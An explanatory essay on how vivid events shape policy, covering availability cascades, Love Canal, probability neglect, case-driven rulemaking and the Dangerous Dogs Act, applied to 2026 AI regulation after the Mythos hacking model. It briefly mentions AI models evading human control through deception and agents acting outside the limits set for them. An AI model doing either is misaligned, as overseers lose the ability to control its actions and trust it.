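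Yearly figures can also hide slow growth. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014. Housing assistance, by contrast, jumped from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in the mid-1970s. Critics of the theory argued that much important change happens as it did with Medicare, with governments making sensible adjustments year after year.

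Segal and Baumgartner tested this claim on 60 categories of US spending from 1947 to 2014. They defined a trend as at least four years of movement in one direction, ignoring any one-year reversal that the next year cancelled out. Almost 65% of the changes belonged to such trends, so the critics were right that gradual movement is common. But the changes within trends had the same high kurtosis as the rest, and about a fifth of the growing trends produced 80% of all the growth. Governments may respond to a need for years but in uneven steps, so a steady rise in AI test scores gives little reason to expect a steady rise in regulation.

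None of these figures show whether a particular jump was too big, because a large correction may be the right size after ten years of neglect.

### When an event breaks through

Many jumps in attention are set off by an event, though most events have no such effect. Research since Birkland's 1997 definition has identified several things that give an event more influence. DeLeo and colleagues list how sudden and severe it is, how people explain its causes, and how existing agencies and laws are arranged. A single event is often not enough to create an opportunity for new policy, which tends to come as experience with a problem accumulates, sometimes including the experience of neighbouring places.

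The opportunity is also short. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and then loses interest as it learns what a solution would cost. Birkland is less pessimistic about the result. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to changes in aviation security around the world that lasted long after public attention had moved elsewhere.

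However, a government can pass a new law without having learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters only put more money into existing programmes, without any check on whether those programmes work. To learn from a disaster, officials have to ask why it happened and whether their tools or their understanding of the problem were at fault. They have to do this in the few weeks or months when the public is watching, although they could have gathered the evidence in the years before.

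### How an availability cascade works

Events gain influence partly because people talk about them. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) builds on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, people express alarm, which makes the danger easier to call to mind, so more people find it plausible and express alarm themselves.

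Kuran and Sunstein use a few neighbours to illustrate the two parts of a cascade. Suppose Ann and Ben say the ground under their street is poisoned. Carl has never tested the soil, but he believes them because he thinks two sensible friends are unlikely to be wrong. This is the informational part, which changes what people actually think.

In the reputational part, people change only what they say. Suppose Carl privately doubts the story but agrees aloud because he doesn't want anyone to call him stupid or callous. Dora then arrives and finds three neighbours who seem alarmed. She doesn't know that Carl is pretending, so she takes his agreement as evidence and becomes sincerely alarmed. She would have felt safe if he had told her his doubts.

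Nobody in this story has been foolish, since few people can test soil and learning from others usually saves effort. But Dora counts one repeated claim as three opinions. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed how strong the pressure to agree can be. Many of his subjects misjudged the length of a line, an easy task, after everyone else in the room had followed his instructions to give the same wrong answer. Far fewer made this mistake when one of his confederates disagreed with the group.

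Some people try to start cascades. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and find them in business and government as well as in campaign groups. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both, and they often do good by forcing a government to face a problem it has long ignored. A cascade can also make people complacent, when they conclude that a serious risk is trivial because nobody else mentions it.

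Kuran and Sunstein call a mass reaction a cascade only if it involves a chain reaction. Millions of people who see the same report and become worried independently do not form one. They think a cascade followed the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb spread, and officials who apparently doubted them went along in public because a denial would have seemed callous. Within 45 days of its creation, a White House commission proposed new airport security measures that would cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Investigators found no evidence of a bomb or a missile.

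### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up beside the old canal, with a school and a playground on top of it.

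The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and state officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide in Lake Ontario fish. The local press published residents' stories of burned children, nauseating smells and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the results in early 1978 but did not consider the levels threatening.

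Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories that June and began going door to door with a petition. She became president of the homeowners' association and the leading availability entrepreneur in the affair. The health department tried to calm residents with figures from controlled studies but did not explain what they meant. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of numbers and burst into tears. Neighbours had little to go on except each other's worries, and an informational cascade can start when people rely on each other in this way.

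In August 1978 the state's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and proposed temporarily moving pregnant women and children under two out of the area. This alarmed the other residents, who wanted to know why they were safe on ground that was unsafe for a baby. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed within weeks to relocate 239 families at the state's expense. President Carter declared a federal emergency.

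Within days of Carter's declaration, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to suggest that officials had overstated the danger, and Carey toned down his statements. But in early 1979 new studies reported very high rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown. Anyone who questioned these figures risked their reputation, because they could be accused of taking part in a cover-up. It took two years for other researchers to discredit the figures.

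In May 1980 the *New York Times* put another study on its front page. The study, leaked before peer review, reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. A scientific panel appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its findings had little influence.

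Congress passed the Superfund law later that year and set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. The EPA had been drafting a law on such sites before the story broke in 1978, so the publicity built political support for an idea officials already had.

Kuran and Sunstein think the danger was greatly exaggerated. They cite follow-up studies by the state health department that found no abnormal health trends among residents. In 1982 the EPA reported no evidence of contamination after taking 6,000 samples from the evacuated area and other places, and federal health officials judged the emergency zone to be as habitable as the comparison areas. Tobacco, meanwhile, was killing about 400,000 Americans a year. Kuran and Sunstein believe that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives annually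 for much less than Superfund cost.

Gibbs drew the opposite lesson, that governments protect people from poisoning only when people force them to. The later evidence is also less reassuring than Kuran and Sunstein's summary. Samples from 1982 are weak evidence of what residents breathed before 1978. State researchers traced thousands of former residents and found no overall excess of cancer, but they reported in 2011 that children born at Love Canal before the evacuation were premature more often than expected.

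The most frightening claims of 1979 and 1980 were wrong, but moving the nearest families off a leaking chemical dump was defensible given what officials knew in August 1978. A cascade explains how a belief spread but doesn't show whether it was true, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that a reader may reject one of their examples without rejecting the mechanism.

### Probability neglect

Frightened people may give little weight to the odds, even when they know them. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, call this probability neglect. In an earlier study, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock,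 it rose only from $7 to $10.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein tested the idea on a real policy question, the limit for arsenic in drinking water. They randomly assigned Harvard law students to four groups of 13 to 20 and asked them the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either one in 100,000 or one in a million. Two groups read only that the disease was cancer, while the other two read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

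| Cancer risk | Plain description: median (mean) | Vivid description: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 ($241) | $100 ($250) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 ($59) | $200 ($212) |

Students who read the plain description offered about four times as much on average to remove the risk that was ten times larger. With the vivid description, the averages hardly differed, and the median was higher for the smaller risk. In an earlier run at the University of Chicago, the median offers with the plain description were $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller, while the vivid description produced a median of $100 for both.

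In a later class, the Harvard students said how much they would have to be paid to accept an electric shock. The offer was real, since anyone who asked for less than the experimenters' price would take part and be paid that price. For a shock the same day, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. For a shock a year later, it was $100 for a certain shock and $50 for a 1% chance. Neither difference was statistically significant.

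The groups of law students were small, and a few extreme answers skewed the averages. Finding no difference among so few people is weak evidence that none exists. Each student also saw only one probability, and a figure such as one in a million is hard to judge without another to compare it with. But the groups that read the plain description also saw only one probability each and still gave different answers for different risks, so the vivid wording seems to have mattered. Similarly, a study of radiation by Peter Sandman and colleagues found that people's reactions to nuclear waste did not change when the risk rose tenfold, whereas their reactions to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements, did.

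Unlike radon, nuclear waste is imposed on people by a company or a government. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued since the 1980s that such differences are legitimate reasons for concern. In his surveys, experts' risk ratings for a technology closely followed the number of people it killed each year. The public also cared about whether people had chosen the risk, whether they could control it, who gained from it, whether it could kill many at once, and whether it threatened future generations. Slovic concluded that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that death counts leave out things people reasonably value.

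Slovic also explained why a minor accident can be important news. A small accident at a new kind of plant may show that the operators do not understand the plant, while a train crash may kill many people without teaching engineers anything new about trains. The public may therefore be sensible to treat the small accident as a sign of worse to come. On this view, strong public concern about a new AI ability can be reasonable even if the ability has hurt nobody.

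This argument justifies some of what Kuran, Sunstein and Zeckhauser regard as error, but not all of it. On Slovic's account, the residents of Love Canal had good reasons to care more about the chemical waste they lived on than about an equal risk from diet, because they had not chosen to live on it and a company had left it there. But those reasons do not justify believing a false miscarriage rate. Dread may likewise explain why someone would pay more to avoid a shock than to avoid losing $20, but it cannot explain why they would pay nearly the same to avoid a 1% chance of a shock as a 99% chance.

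### From pathogens to hacking to uncontrolled agents

Attention in AI policy has moved between dangers that specialists already knew about. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models that most concerned the government by three examples of what they might do: help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; or evade human control through deception. Each of these dangers has since been the top concern in AI policy, in the order the definition lists them.

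Biological misuse was the first danger to draw attention. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data than for other models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The AI model Mythos turned attention to hacking in April 2026. In early May, the White House was circulating a 16-page draft order, and the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said developers might have to prove new models safe first, "just like an FDA drug". The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, distanced the administration from the idea that same evening (Bailey, 2026, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*). The order Trump signed in June set up a benchmark only for hacking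 ability. That summer, attention shifted to AI agents that had acted outside the limits set for them.

Some of this shift was a sensible response to evidence. AI's hacking skills had improved sharply, and officials ought to attend to a danger when it becomes practical. But Mythos did not make pathogens any less dangerous, and a government that was simply updating its view of the risks would have added a hacking test to a biological one. Instead, concern about hacking displaced concern about biology. The danger a government focuses on also affects the remedy it chooses. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* observes that giving trusted companies early access works unusually well for hacking, because the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it. Early access to a model that can design a pathogen offers no such quick fix. Bailey adds that developers disclose much less about dangers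 outside weapons and hacking, such as harm to users' mental health.

The events of 2026 fit the idea of a cascade only in part. Anthropic somewhat resembled an availability entrepreneur, since it announced the danger, chose the moment and stood to gain from a reputation for powerful models. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos itself and found a marked advance, so Anthropic's claims did not spread by repetition alone. The Fable episode in June is harder to judge. At least five companies called officials after Amazon reported its bypass, and nobody has said publicly whether they had tested the model or were passing on the same report. If the companies had run their own tests, officials had several pieces of evidence; otherwise officials were in Dora's position. The pressure to conform was weak, since more than 80 security specialists publicly opposed the restrictions within two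 days.

### Whether Mythos was unforeseen

Officials have an incentive to call a shock unforeseeable. As DeLeo and colleagues explain, the claim makes the event look like bad luck rather than something someone should have prevented, so officials get less of the blame. The public record before April 7, 2026 contains many warnings that AI would become good at hacking, although none included the date or the size of the jump that Mythos made.

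Government bodies warned early about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The 2023 executive order described automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which is what Mythos does. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The Trump administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks.

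Technical signs accumulated at the same time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists many of them. In 2024 Google's Project Zero reported the first previously unknown software vulnerability found by an AI model. For most of 2025, AI models were reported to have found such vulnerabilities one at a time or by the dozen. Then Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software. Two months later, by Anthropic's count, Mythos had found thousands.

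The UK's AI Security Institute was measuring a different skill, the ability to carry out a whole attack. It built a simulated company network that an intruder could take over in 32 steps. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and 22 in its best run. Mythos averaged 22 and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. People who followed this test could see that models were getting closer to finishing, but could not have known that the next one would succeed.

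Real attacks also provided evidence. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, automating 80 to 90% of the work. Just Security notes that the hackers' tools were fairly unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In early 2026 a single attacker reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

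Developers also warned about their own products. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex with a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, in which it treated the model as the first to reach that level.

Several organisations acted on the warnings. The British institute kept building harder tests. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for automated defence that ended in August 2025. The AI systems in it found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. OpenAI began a programme to give verified defenders its more capable hacking tools. Most of these organisations were technical bodies or companies, and none could write rules for the whole industry.

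For much of this period, the part of the US government that could make such rules moved away from doing so. The testing unit developed under the 2023 order continued as CAISI after the order's repeal, but the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026. Bailey calls the result a "self-inflicted blind spot", since a company can hardly keep a government informed about its next model while that government officially treats it as a threat. CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft came in May, a month after Mythos.

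Hindsight makes all this look easier than it was. Officials in 2025 also heard warnings about pathogens, election fraud and mass unemployment, and nobody could tell them which would come true first. According to IAPS, the UK government had estimated that AI's hacking abilities doubled every eight months, and later revised the figure to four. Even a government that planned around the earlier trend would have been late.

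But some useful preparations did not depend on knowing the date. A hospital or a water company needs prompt warning of software flaws and help fixing them, whether a person or a machine finds them. Yet in the year before Mythos, the two main US catalogues of known vulnerabilities had funding and operational problems, and the centre that shares warnings with state and local governments lost federal money.

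## How a single case distorts the rule made from it

A vivid event can push a government to act and also shape the rule that follows. Lawyers have long argued about this second effect, because courts in Britain and the United States make much of their law while settling disputes. A judge decides a dispute between two parties and gives a reason, and other courts then apply that reason to people who had no part in the dispute. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called this method a merit of the common law. On the usual view, a judge can see from a real dispute how a rule will work in practice, whereas a legislature has to guess.

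Schauer argues that a real dispute is more likely to mislead. It is only one of the many events that the rule will govern, and often a strange one. Holmes warned that "great cases" and "hard cases" make bad law. Schauer suspects that even ordinary cases do, because the judge is looking at one when writing the rule.

### Why an odd case looks typical

The availability heuristic, which also drives public alarm, is part of the explanation. A judge who has spent weeks on one dispute is likely to overestimate how many future disputes will resemble it.

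Knowing about this bias does not remove it. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called anchoring, in which the first example or number people meet shifts their later estimates towards it, even after experimenters tell them to ignore it. A judge may accept that the present case is unusual, try to allow for that, and still not allow enough. Issue framing adds to the problem because the judge looks for the first case's striking features in other cases, and so tends to think of similar cases for comparison.

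Judges also have to decide the case they are studying. Schauer thinks the duty to reach a fair result for two particular parties may narrow a judge's attention, much as pilots who concentrate on their controls sometimes fail to see another aircraft in plain view.

The cases that reach higher courts are unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen lawsuits, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. An appeal court that made tobacco law from that lawsuit would be basing it on the case most favorable to the company. Courts also hear about a rule mainly when it goes wrong. If a rule gives the right answer 99% of the time and only the other 1% leads to lawsuits, judges will think the rule is much less reliable than it is and may replace it with a worse one.

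Most of this psychological evidence comes from experiments in which people estimate how common something is, which is a different task from writing a rule. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, cites a closer test by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon. They asked people to decide whether a defendant was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper, which the law protects more strongly against libel suits. Some participants read that the defendant had a good character, and others that the defendant had a bad one. Those who read the favourable description tended to find for the defendant. They also became more inclined to think that a bulletin board is like a newspaper, although the defendant's character has no bearing on that question. Rachlinski leaves open whether judges are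 as susceptible.

### Examples from courts and legislatures

In 1960 a group of civil rights leaders placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* criticising the treatment of demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel over mostly trivial errors, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court, which was protective of the civil rights movement, ruled in 1964 that a public official can win such a case only with convincing proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that no other country had followed this rule. They think the Court would almost certainly have written a different one if it had first heard a more typical libel case, in which a newspaper accuses a local official of financial misconduct. They accept that the rule may still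 be a good one.

Schauer adds *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 case about when courts should admit expert testimony. The tyre's owner had driven it until it was bald, after several poor repairs, but the expert blamed the manufacturer when it failed. The Court produced a rule well suited to bogus experts, without data on how many experts are bogus. Schauer admits that his examples may not be typical and says they prove only that the distortion can happen.

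A legislature can write a rule with no case before it, but Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that legislatures, and occasionally agencies, increasingly make the same mistake when they act after a notorious event. Besides Megan's Law, they list statutes that commemorate missing people and victims of drunk drivers, violent partners and campus crime. Legislative hearings now often feature victims instead of experts. Politicians choose sympathetic victims as examples and are very unlikely to pass a law that would have failed the victim they chose. Some legislators may realise that such a law is somewhat misdirected, but they vote for it because the public is outraged and a law in a victim's name is the easy response.

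Schauer and Zeckhauser compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. Events that share the case's essential features lie in the full shadow, and a rule based on the case will suit them. The surrounding penumbra contains events that resemble the case only in part, and when the case is famous, people are tempted to apply its lesson to those events too.

Their most detailed example is the arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Black professor at Harvard, in July 2009. Gates was trying to force open the jammed door of his own house in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when a passer-by took him for a possible burglar. Sergeant James Crowley answered the call, the two men argued, and Crowley arrested him. Some commentators saw racial profiling, and others saw an unfair attack on a dedicated officer. The city appointed a commission whose recommendations seemed certain to influence policy. But Gates was a small,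 neatly dressed scholar with a cane, and Crowley taught other officers how to avoid profiling. Much more commonly, a white officer tells young Black men on a street to move along, and a policy built on the Gates arrest might not help those men.

Schauer and Zeckhauser's evidence on statutes is weaker than this list suggests, because a law's name shows what prompted it but may show little about its content. The Brady Law is named after James Brady, the press secretary shot during the attempt to assassinate President Reagan. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that this was an unusual trigger, since gun control mostly targets professional criminals and domestic violence. Yet the law's main requirement, a background check on people who buy guns from dealers, is as relevant to a violent husband as to an assassin, so an unusual event apparently led to a rule with a broad basis. Proving distortion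 would require comparing a statute with the one legislators would have written without the famous case, and Schauer and Zeckhauser do not attempt this for any of the laws they name.

### An invented example: 100 uses of one capability

Suppose an AI model can find flaws in software, and officials have records of 100 uses. The numbers are invented. In 60 uses, people examine software that belongs to them or their employer. In the other 40 they examine someone else's, and two of those uses are by attackers who go on to break into a company. One attacker asks the model for a finished attack program. The other asks only for a list of flaws and writes the program without help. Three professional testers with the owner's permission also ask for finished attack programs.

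An official who studies only the two attacks will notice that both involved someone else's software, and may ban all uses that do. If the official studied all 100, they would see that most of these uses are harmless, and might ban only requests for finished attack programs against someone else's software.

| | Rule drafted from the 2 harmful uses | Rule drafted from all 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses stopped | 2 | 1 |
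| Harmful uses missed | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless uses blocked | 38 | 3 |
| Total errors | 38 | 4 |

The first official knows that 100% of the attacks involved someone else's software. To judge the ban, that official also needs to know what share of all uses involving someone else's software are attacks. That share is 2 in 40, or 5%, and nobody can work it out from the two attacks alone.

The totals count a missed attack and a blocked tester as equal errors, which few people would accept. If one missed attack does as much harm as 35 wrongly blocked uses, the two rules are equally good, and if it does more, the broad ban is better. Schauer and Zeckhauser concede that strict regulation of the average case is sometimes the only or most effective way to prevent a rare and serious harm. They object to an official who imposes the ban in the mistaken belief that most of these users are attackers.

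However, the ban's perfect record on attacks comes from testing it on the same two attacks that inspired it. Suppose the next 100 uses divide in the same way, except that the second attacker is now an employee searching the employer's own software. The ban misses this attack and blocks 39 harmless uses. The narrower rule still misses one attack but blocks only three harmless uses, so it is better no matter how much harm an attack does. The ban could be better under other invented numbers, but an official who has seen only two attacks cannot tell which numbers are realistic.

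### A mathematical model of hard cases

In the accounts so far, the rulemaker misjudges what is typical. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) instead models a court that knows which rule is best but sometimes chooses a worse one, because it cares about the people in front of it as well as the law.

Each case in the basic model has two relevant facts, scored from 0 to 1, but the law can take account of only the first. As an illustration, let the first be how serious a defendant's conduct was, and the second how much hardship the defendant would suffer by losing. Ideally the defendant would win whenever the hardship score is higher than the seriousness score. But suppose hardship is too difficult to prove, so the court can announce only a cut-off for seriousness, below which defendants win. If every combination of scores is equally likely, the best cut-off, *H*, is 0.5. The court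 chooses the actual cut-off, *r*, to maximise

U = −|r − H| + e × (1 if the right party wins this case, 0 if not)

The first term is the loss caused by departing from the best rule, and *e* measures how much the court cares about the result of this dispute.

Suppose a defendant has a seriousness score of 0.6 and a hardship score of 0.8, and *e* is 0.2. The defendant ought to win but would lose under a cut-off of 0.5. The court loses 0.1 and gains 0.2 by raising the cut-off to 0.6, so it does. From then on, people with seriousness scores between 0.5 and 0.6 will win even if losing would cause them no hardship. If the defendant's seriousness score had been 0.75, the court would have lost 0.25 by raising the cut-off far enough, so it would have kept the good rule and let the defendant lose.

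The court therefore distorts the rule when the best rule would give the wrong result in this case and *e* exceeds the distance between the seriousness score and 0.5. Important disputes distort the rule more than minor ones, which fits Holmes's remark about great cases. Close cases distort it more often than clear ones, but by less, because a small shift is enough to change the winner. If *e* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, about one case in six produces a distorted rule, so most cases in this model make good law. Shahshahani calculates that the average shift across all cases is 1/48 of the scale.

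The saying fails completely if the law can account for every relevant fact, because the best rule then always gives the right result. It also fails when the dispute matters too little to the court or lies too far from the cut-off. Shahshahani gives the example of Cindy Lee Garcia, an actress who received death threats after film-makers dubbed over her lines with insults to the Prophet Muhammad. In 2014 a panel of appeal judges stretched copyright law to help her, but a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision the next year. Shahshahani suggests that the larger panel could resist doing the same because the hardship fell on only one person. Courts can also avoid the problem if they can spare one party without changing the rule. Equity, the body of law that lets judges depart from strict rules in individual cases, has this advantage.

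Shahshahani then adds a lawyer who picks cases in order to change the law. A lawyer with only modest influence over which case the court hears improves the rules on average, even if the lawyer's aims are extreme, because cases that would produce a bad rule for society often produce a bad one for the lawyer too. But an extreme lawyer with enough power to wait for the perfect case does more harm than good.

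The model shows what follows if judges give special weight to the case before them, but it cannot prove that they do. It also assumes that later judges cannot change the rule. If it is right about judges' motives, though, better statistics will not solve the problem, because the court in the model already knows that the case is unusual.

### The replies of Sherwin and Rachlinski

In *Judges as Rulemakers*, the legal scholar Emily Sherwin accepts that a live dispute is more likely to distort a rule than to improve it, but argues that judges rarely look at one dispute alone. A judge who feels bound by precedent has to search earlier decisions for a rule that applies, and so sees other sets of facts. If the existing rule would give a bad result in the current dispute, the judge will usually find at least one earlier case in which it gave a good one.

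Analogy helps in a similar way. Sherwin describes a dispute over a cave between the owner of the land above it and the owner of the entrance. Earlier courts had awarded underground minerals to the owner of the surface, so a judge might award that owner the cave too. Sherwin thinks the likeness between caves and minerals proves nothing, but that searching for analogies is useful because it makes the judge compare many disputes and usually leads to a narrow ruling about underground property instead of a sweeping new principle. She offers no data, and she concedes that both habits can preserve old mistakes and that they work only while judges follow them without much reflection.

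Precedent also gives less guidance on complicated subjects. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated a court that had already decided 100 cases and measured how often those decisions left the result of a new case open. When only one fact mattered, the new case was open 1.8% of the time. The figure rose to 20.6% with two relevant facts and 48.8% with three, and with ten the earlier decisions settled none of the simulated cases. AI models differ in their abilities, safeguards, users and method of release, so even a long series of decisions about individual models might settle little about the next one.

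Rachlinski agrees with much of the criticism of judges but thinks legislatures have weaknesses too. Courts revisit a question as new disputes arise, and they see it from different sides. In one case a borrower sues a credit card company over a misleading interest rate, and in another the company sues a borrower who has not paid. A legislature usually sees only the choice between keeping the present law and changing it. Appeal courts correct trial courts, and courts in different states can compare results, but a statute stands until the legislature returns to it. Courts can do little more than award money or issue an order against a particular party, which limits the damage from a bad idea, whereas a legislature can tax, ban or reorganise an entire industry.

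This freedom allows a legislature to fit a law too closely to one event. Rachlinski compares the mistake to overfitting in statistics, where a formula matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. His example is the Superfund law that followed Love Canal. One solvent and easily identified company had dumped the waste at Love Canal, and families lived on the site. A law that made those responsible pay for a thorough clean-up suited those facts. At many other sites, some of the polluters had gone bankrupt, so the remaining companies had to pay their share, and the law required expensive clean-ups even on undeveloped land.

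Rachlinski's comparison with overfitting explains why the law fitted other sites badly. The simpler claim, that the vivid example of Love Canal frightened Congress into acting, can explain only why Congress passed a law, and the country may have needed one. The comparison may overstate how much Love Canal shaped the law's content, however, since the EPA had begun drafting legislation before the story broke. Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures are better in general, and that the choice between them depends on the problem.

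### From courts to one AI model

Like judges, the officials behind the June 12 directive were deciding about a single case, which reached them because something had gone wrong. They had to decide within a day. Amazon had called the administration about a way past Fable's safeguards, and people don't make such calls about harmless answers. Officials also regarded the matter as one of national security, and in Shahshahani's model important disputes are the most likely to distort a rule.

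But the directive applied to two models from one company, so it was not a general rule. For this reason, Schauer excludes laws aimed at an identified person or firm from his argument. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick misjudged Fable, the mistake directly harmed Anthropic and its users. The distortion Schauer describes begins when officials and developers treat such a decision as the standard for other models. That may have started two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

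Schauer advises courts to rule narrowly and give few reasons until they have seen more cases. Lutnick's letter was narrow and gave few reasons, but it was also private, and officials later explained it in several different ways. A developer or a later official therefore can't compare the earlier decisions, as Sherwin expects a judge to do. No other agency reviewed the letter before it went out.

In other respects an executive decision may do less lasting damage than a court ruling or a statute. Commerce removed the controls after 18 days, while Shahshahani's court remains bound by its rule. Officials can also ask a single company to fix a specific problem. Like equity in law, this lets them handle an unusual case without changing the general rules.

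Schauer's advice to wait for more cases is harder to follow when the next case could be a serious attack. An unusual case may also become typical. A badly repaired bald tyre will always be a poor guide to tyres in general, but competitors may soon match a frontier model's abilities, and a rule written for that model could then suit ordinary products.

The executive order of June 2 is a better example of a case-driven rule than the directive that followed it, because it applies to every participating developer but its tests cover only hacking, the ability Mythos had just drawn attention to.

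## Why governments reach for tools they already have

After a shocking event, officials know which danger they have to address, but they seldom have time to design a new response. Drafting a law from scratch takes months, and public attention may last only weeks. Officials therefore tend to use a power they already hold or a proposal someone has already written. Either may suit the new problem badly because it was made for a different one.

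### Solutions that wait for problems

Kingdon, who named focusing events, built on the "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In their model, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide arise largely independently, and which ones combine depends on what is around at the time. An organisation contains, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the three rejected the idea that policymaking goes through identifiable stages, from problem to remedy.

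Kingdon applied this to government in a 1984 book, and the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces the main passages. People often develop solutions out of self-interest, to keep a job or expand a unit, and promote them in one debate after another. Specialists in agencies, congressional offices, universities and interest groups circulate papers, propose bills and revise them after criticism. Kingdon compares this to the "primeval soup" in which molecules drifted before life began. Most ideas fade, and those that last have usually had years of "softening up".

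Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's line that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They prepare early because policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable answer.

An old proposal can still be a good solution. Critics may have spent ten years finding its faults, which is more scrutiny than a bill written over a weekend will get. The danger is that officials adopt it because it is available, without asking whether it fits the problem. Kingdon's account is hard to refute, since almost every policy resembles some earlier proposal. Testing it on a particular law requires checking whether the remedy is older than the event and asking why officials preferred it to the other available remedies.

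### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

Britain had laws on dangerous dogs long before 1991. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (Forster, 2025) cites an 1839 Act that made it a crime to let ferocious, unmuzzled dogs loose in London, and the Dogs Act 1871. Under the 1871 Act, magistrates could order the owner of a dangerous dog of any breed to control it, or order its destruction. Parliament strengthened those powers in 1989.

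Two or three widely reported attacks in the late 1980s and early 1990s turned large dogs into a public issue. Harding's *Dangerous dog legislation, controversies and debates* (2022) reports that the press wrote mostly about rottweilers, not pit bulls. In May 1991, a pit bull terrier severely injured a six-year-old girl, Rukhsana Khan, in Bradford. Sociology Lens' *Dangerous Dogs Revisited* describes the resulting law as emergency legislation supported by both the Conservative government and the Labour opposition. The bill passed all its House of Commons stages in one day, June 10, and became law on July 25, less than ten weeks after the attack.

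Section 1 of the Act prohibits people from breeding, selling or giving away certain types of dog "bred for fighting". Existing owners could keep their dogs only under strict conditions, including a muzzle and lead in public. The list soon had four types on it: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese Tosa, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. It did not include Rottweilers. Parkinson points out that, apart from pit bull terriers, very few dogs of the listed types have ever lived in the UK.

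A breed ban was a ready-made remedy. Schiavone recounts in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* that laws against particular breeds had been spreading across the United States since the 1980s. The main alternative in Britain was compulsory registration of all dogs, which animal welfare groups had long wanted and the government had opposed. A ban on pit bulls also affected far fewer owners than registration or a ban on rottweilers would have.

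Alongside its breed ban, however, Section 3 of the Act made it an offence to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control in a public place, which is close to what most of its critics say they want.

Section 1 was hard to apply. Britain's Kennel Club refuses to recognise the pit bull as a breed (Hallsworth, 2011), so the law covers a "type", which police and courts identify by a dog's appearance. The owner has to prove that a suspected dog is not of that type. At first, courts had to order the destruction of any dog kept illegally, but in 1997 Parliament allowed them to spare dogs that posed no danger.

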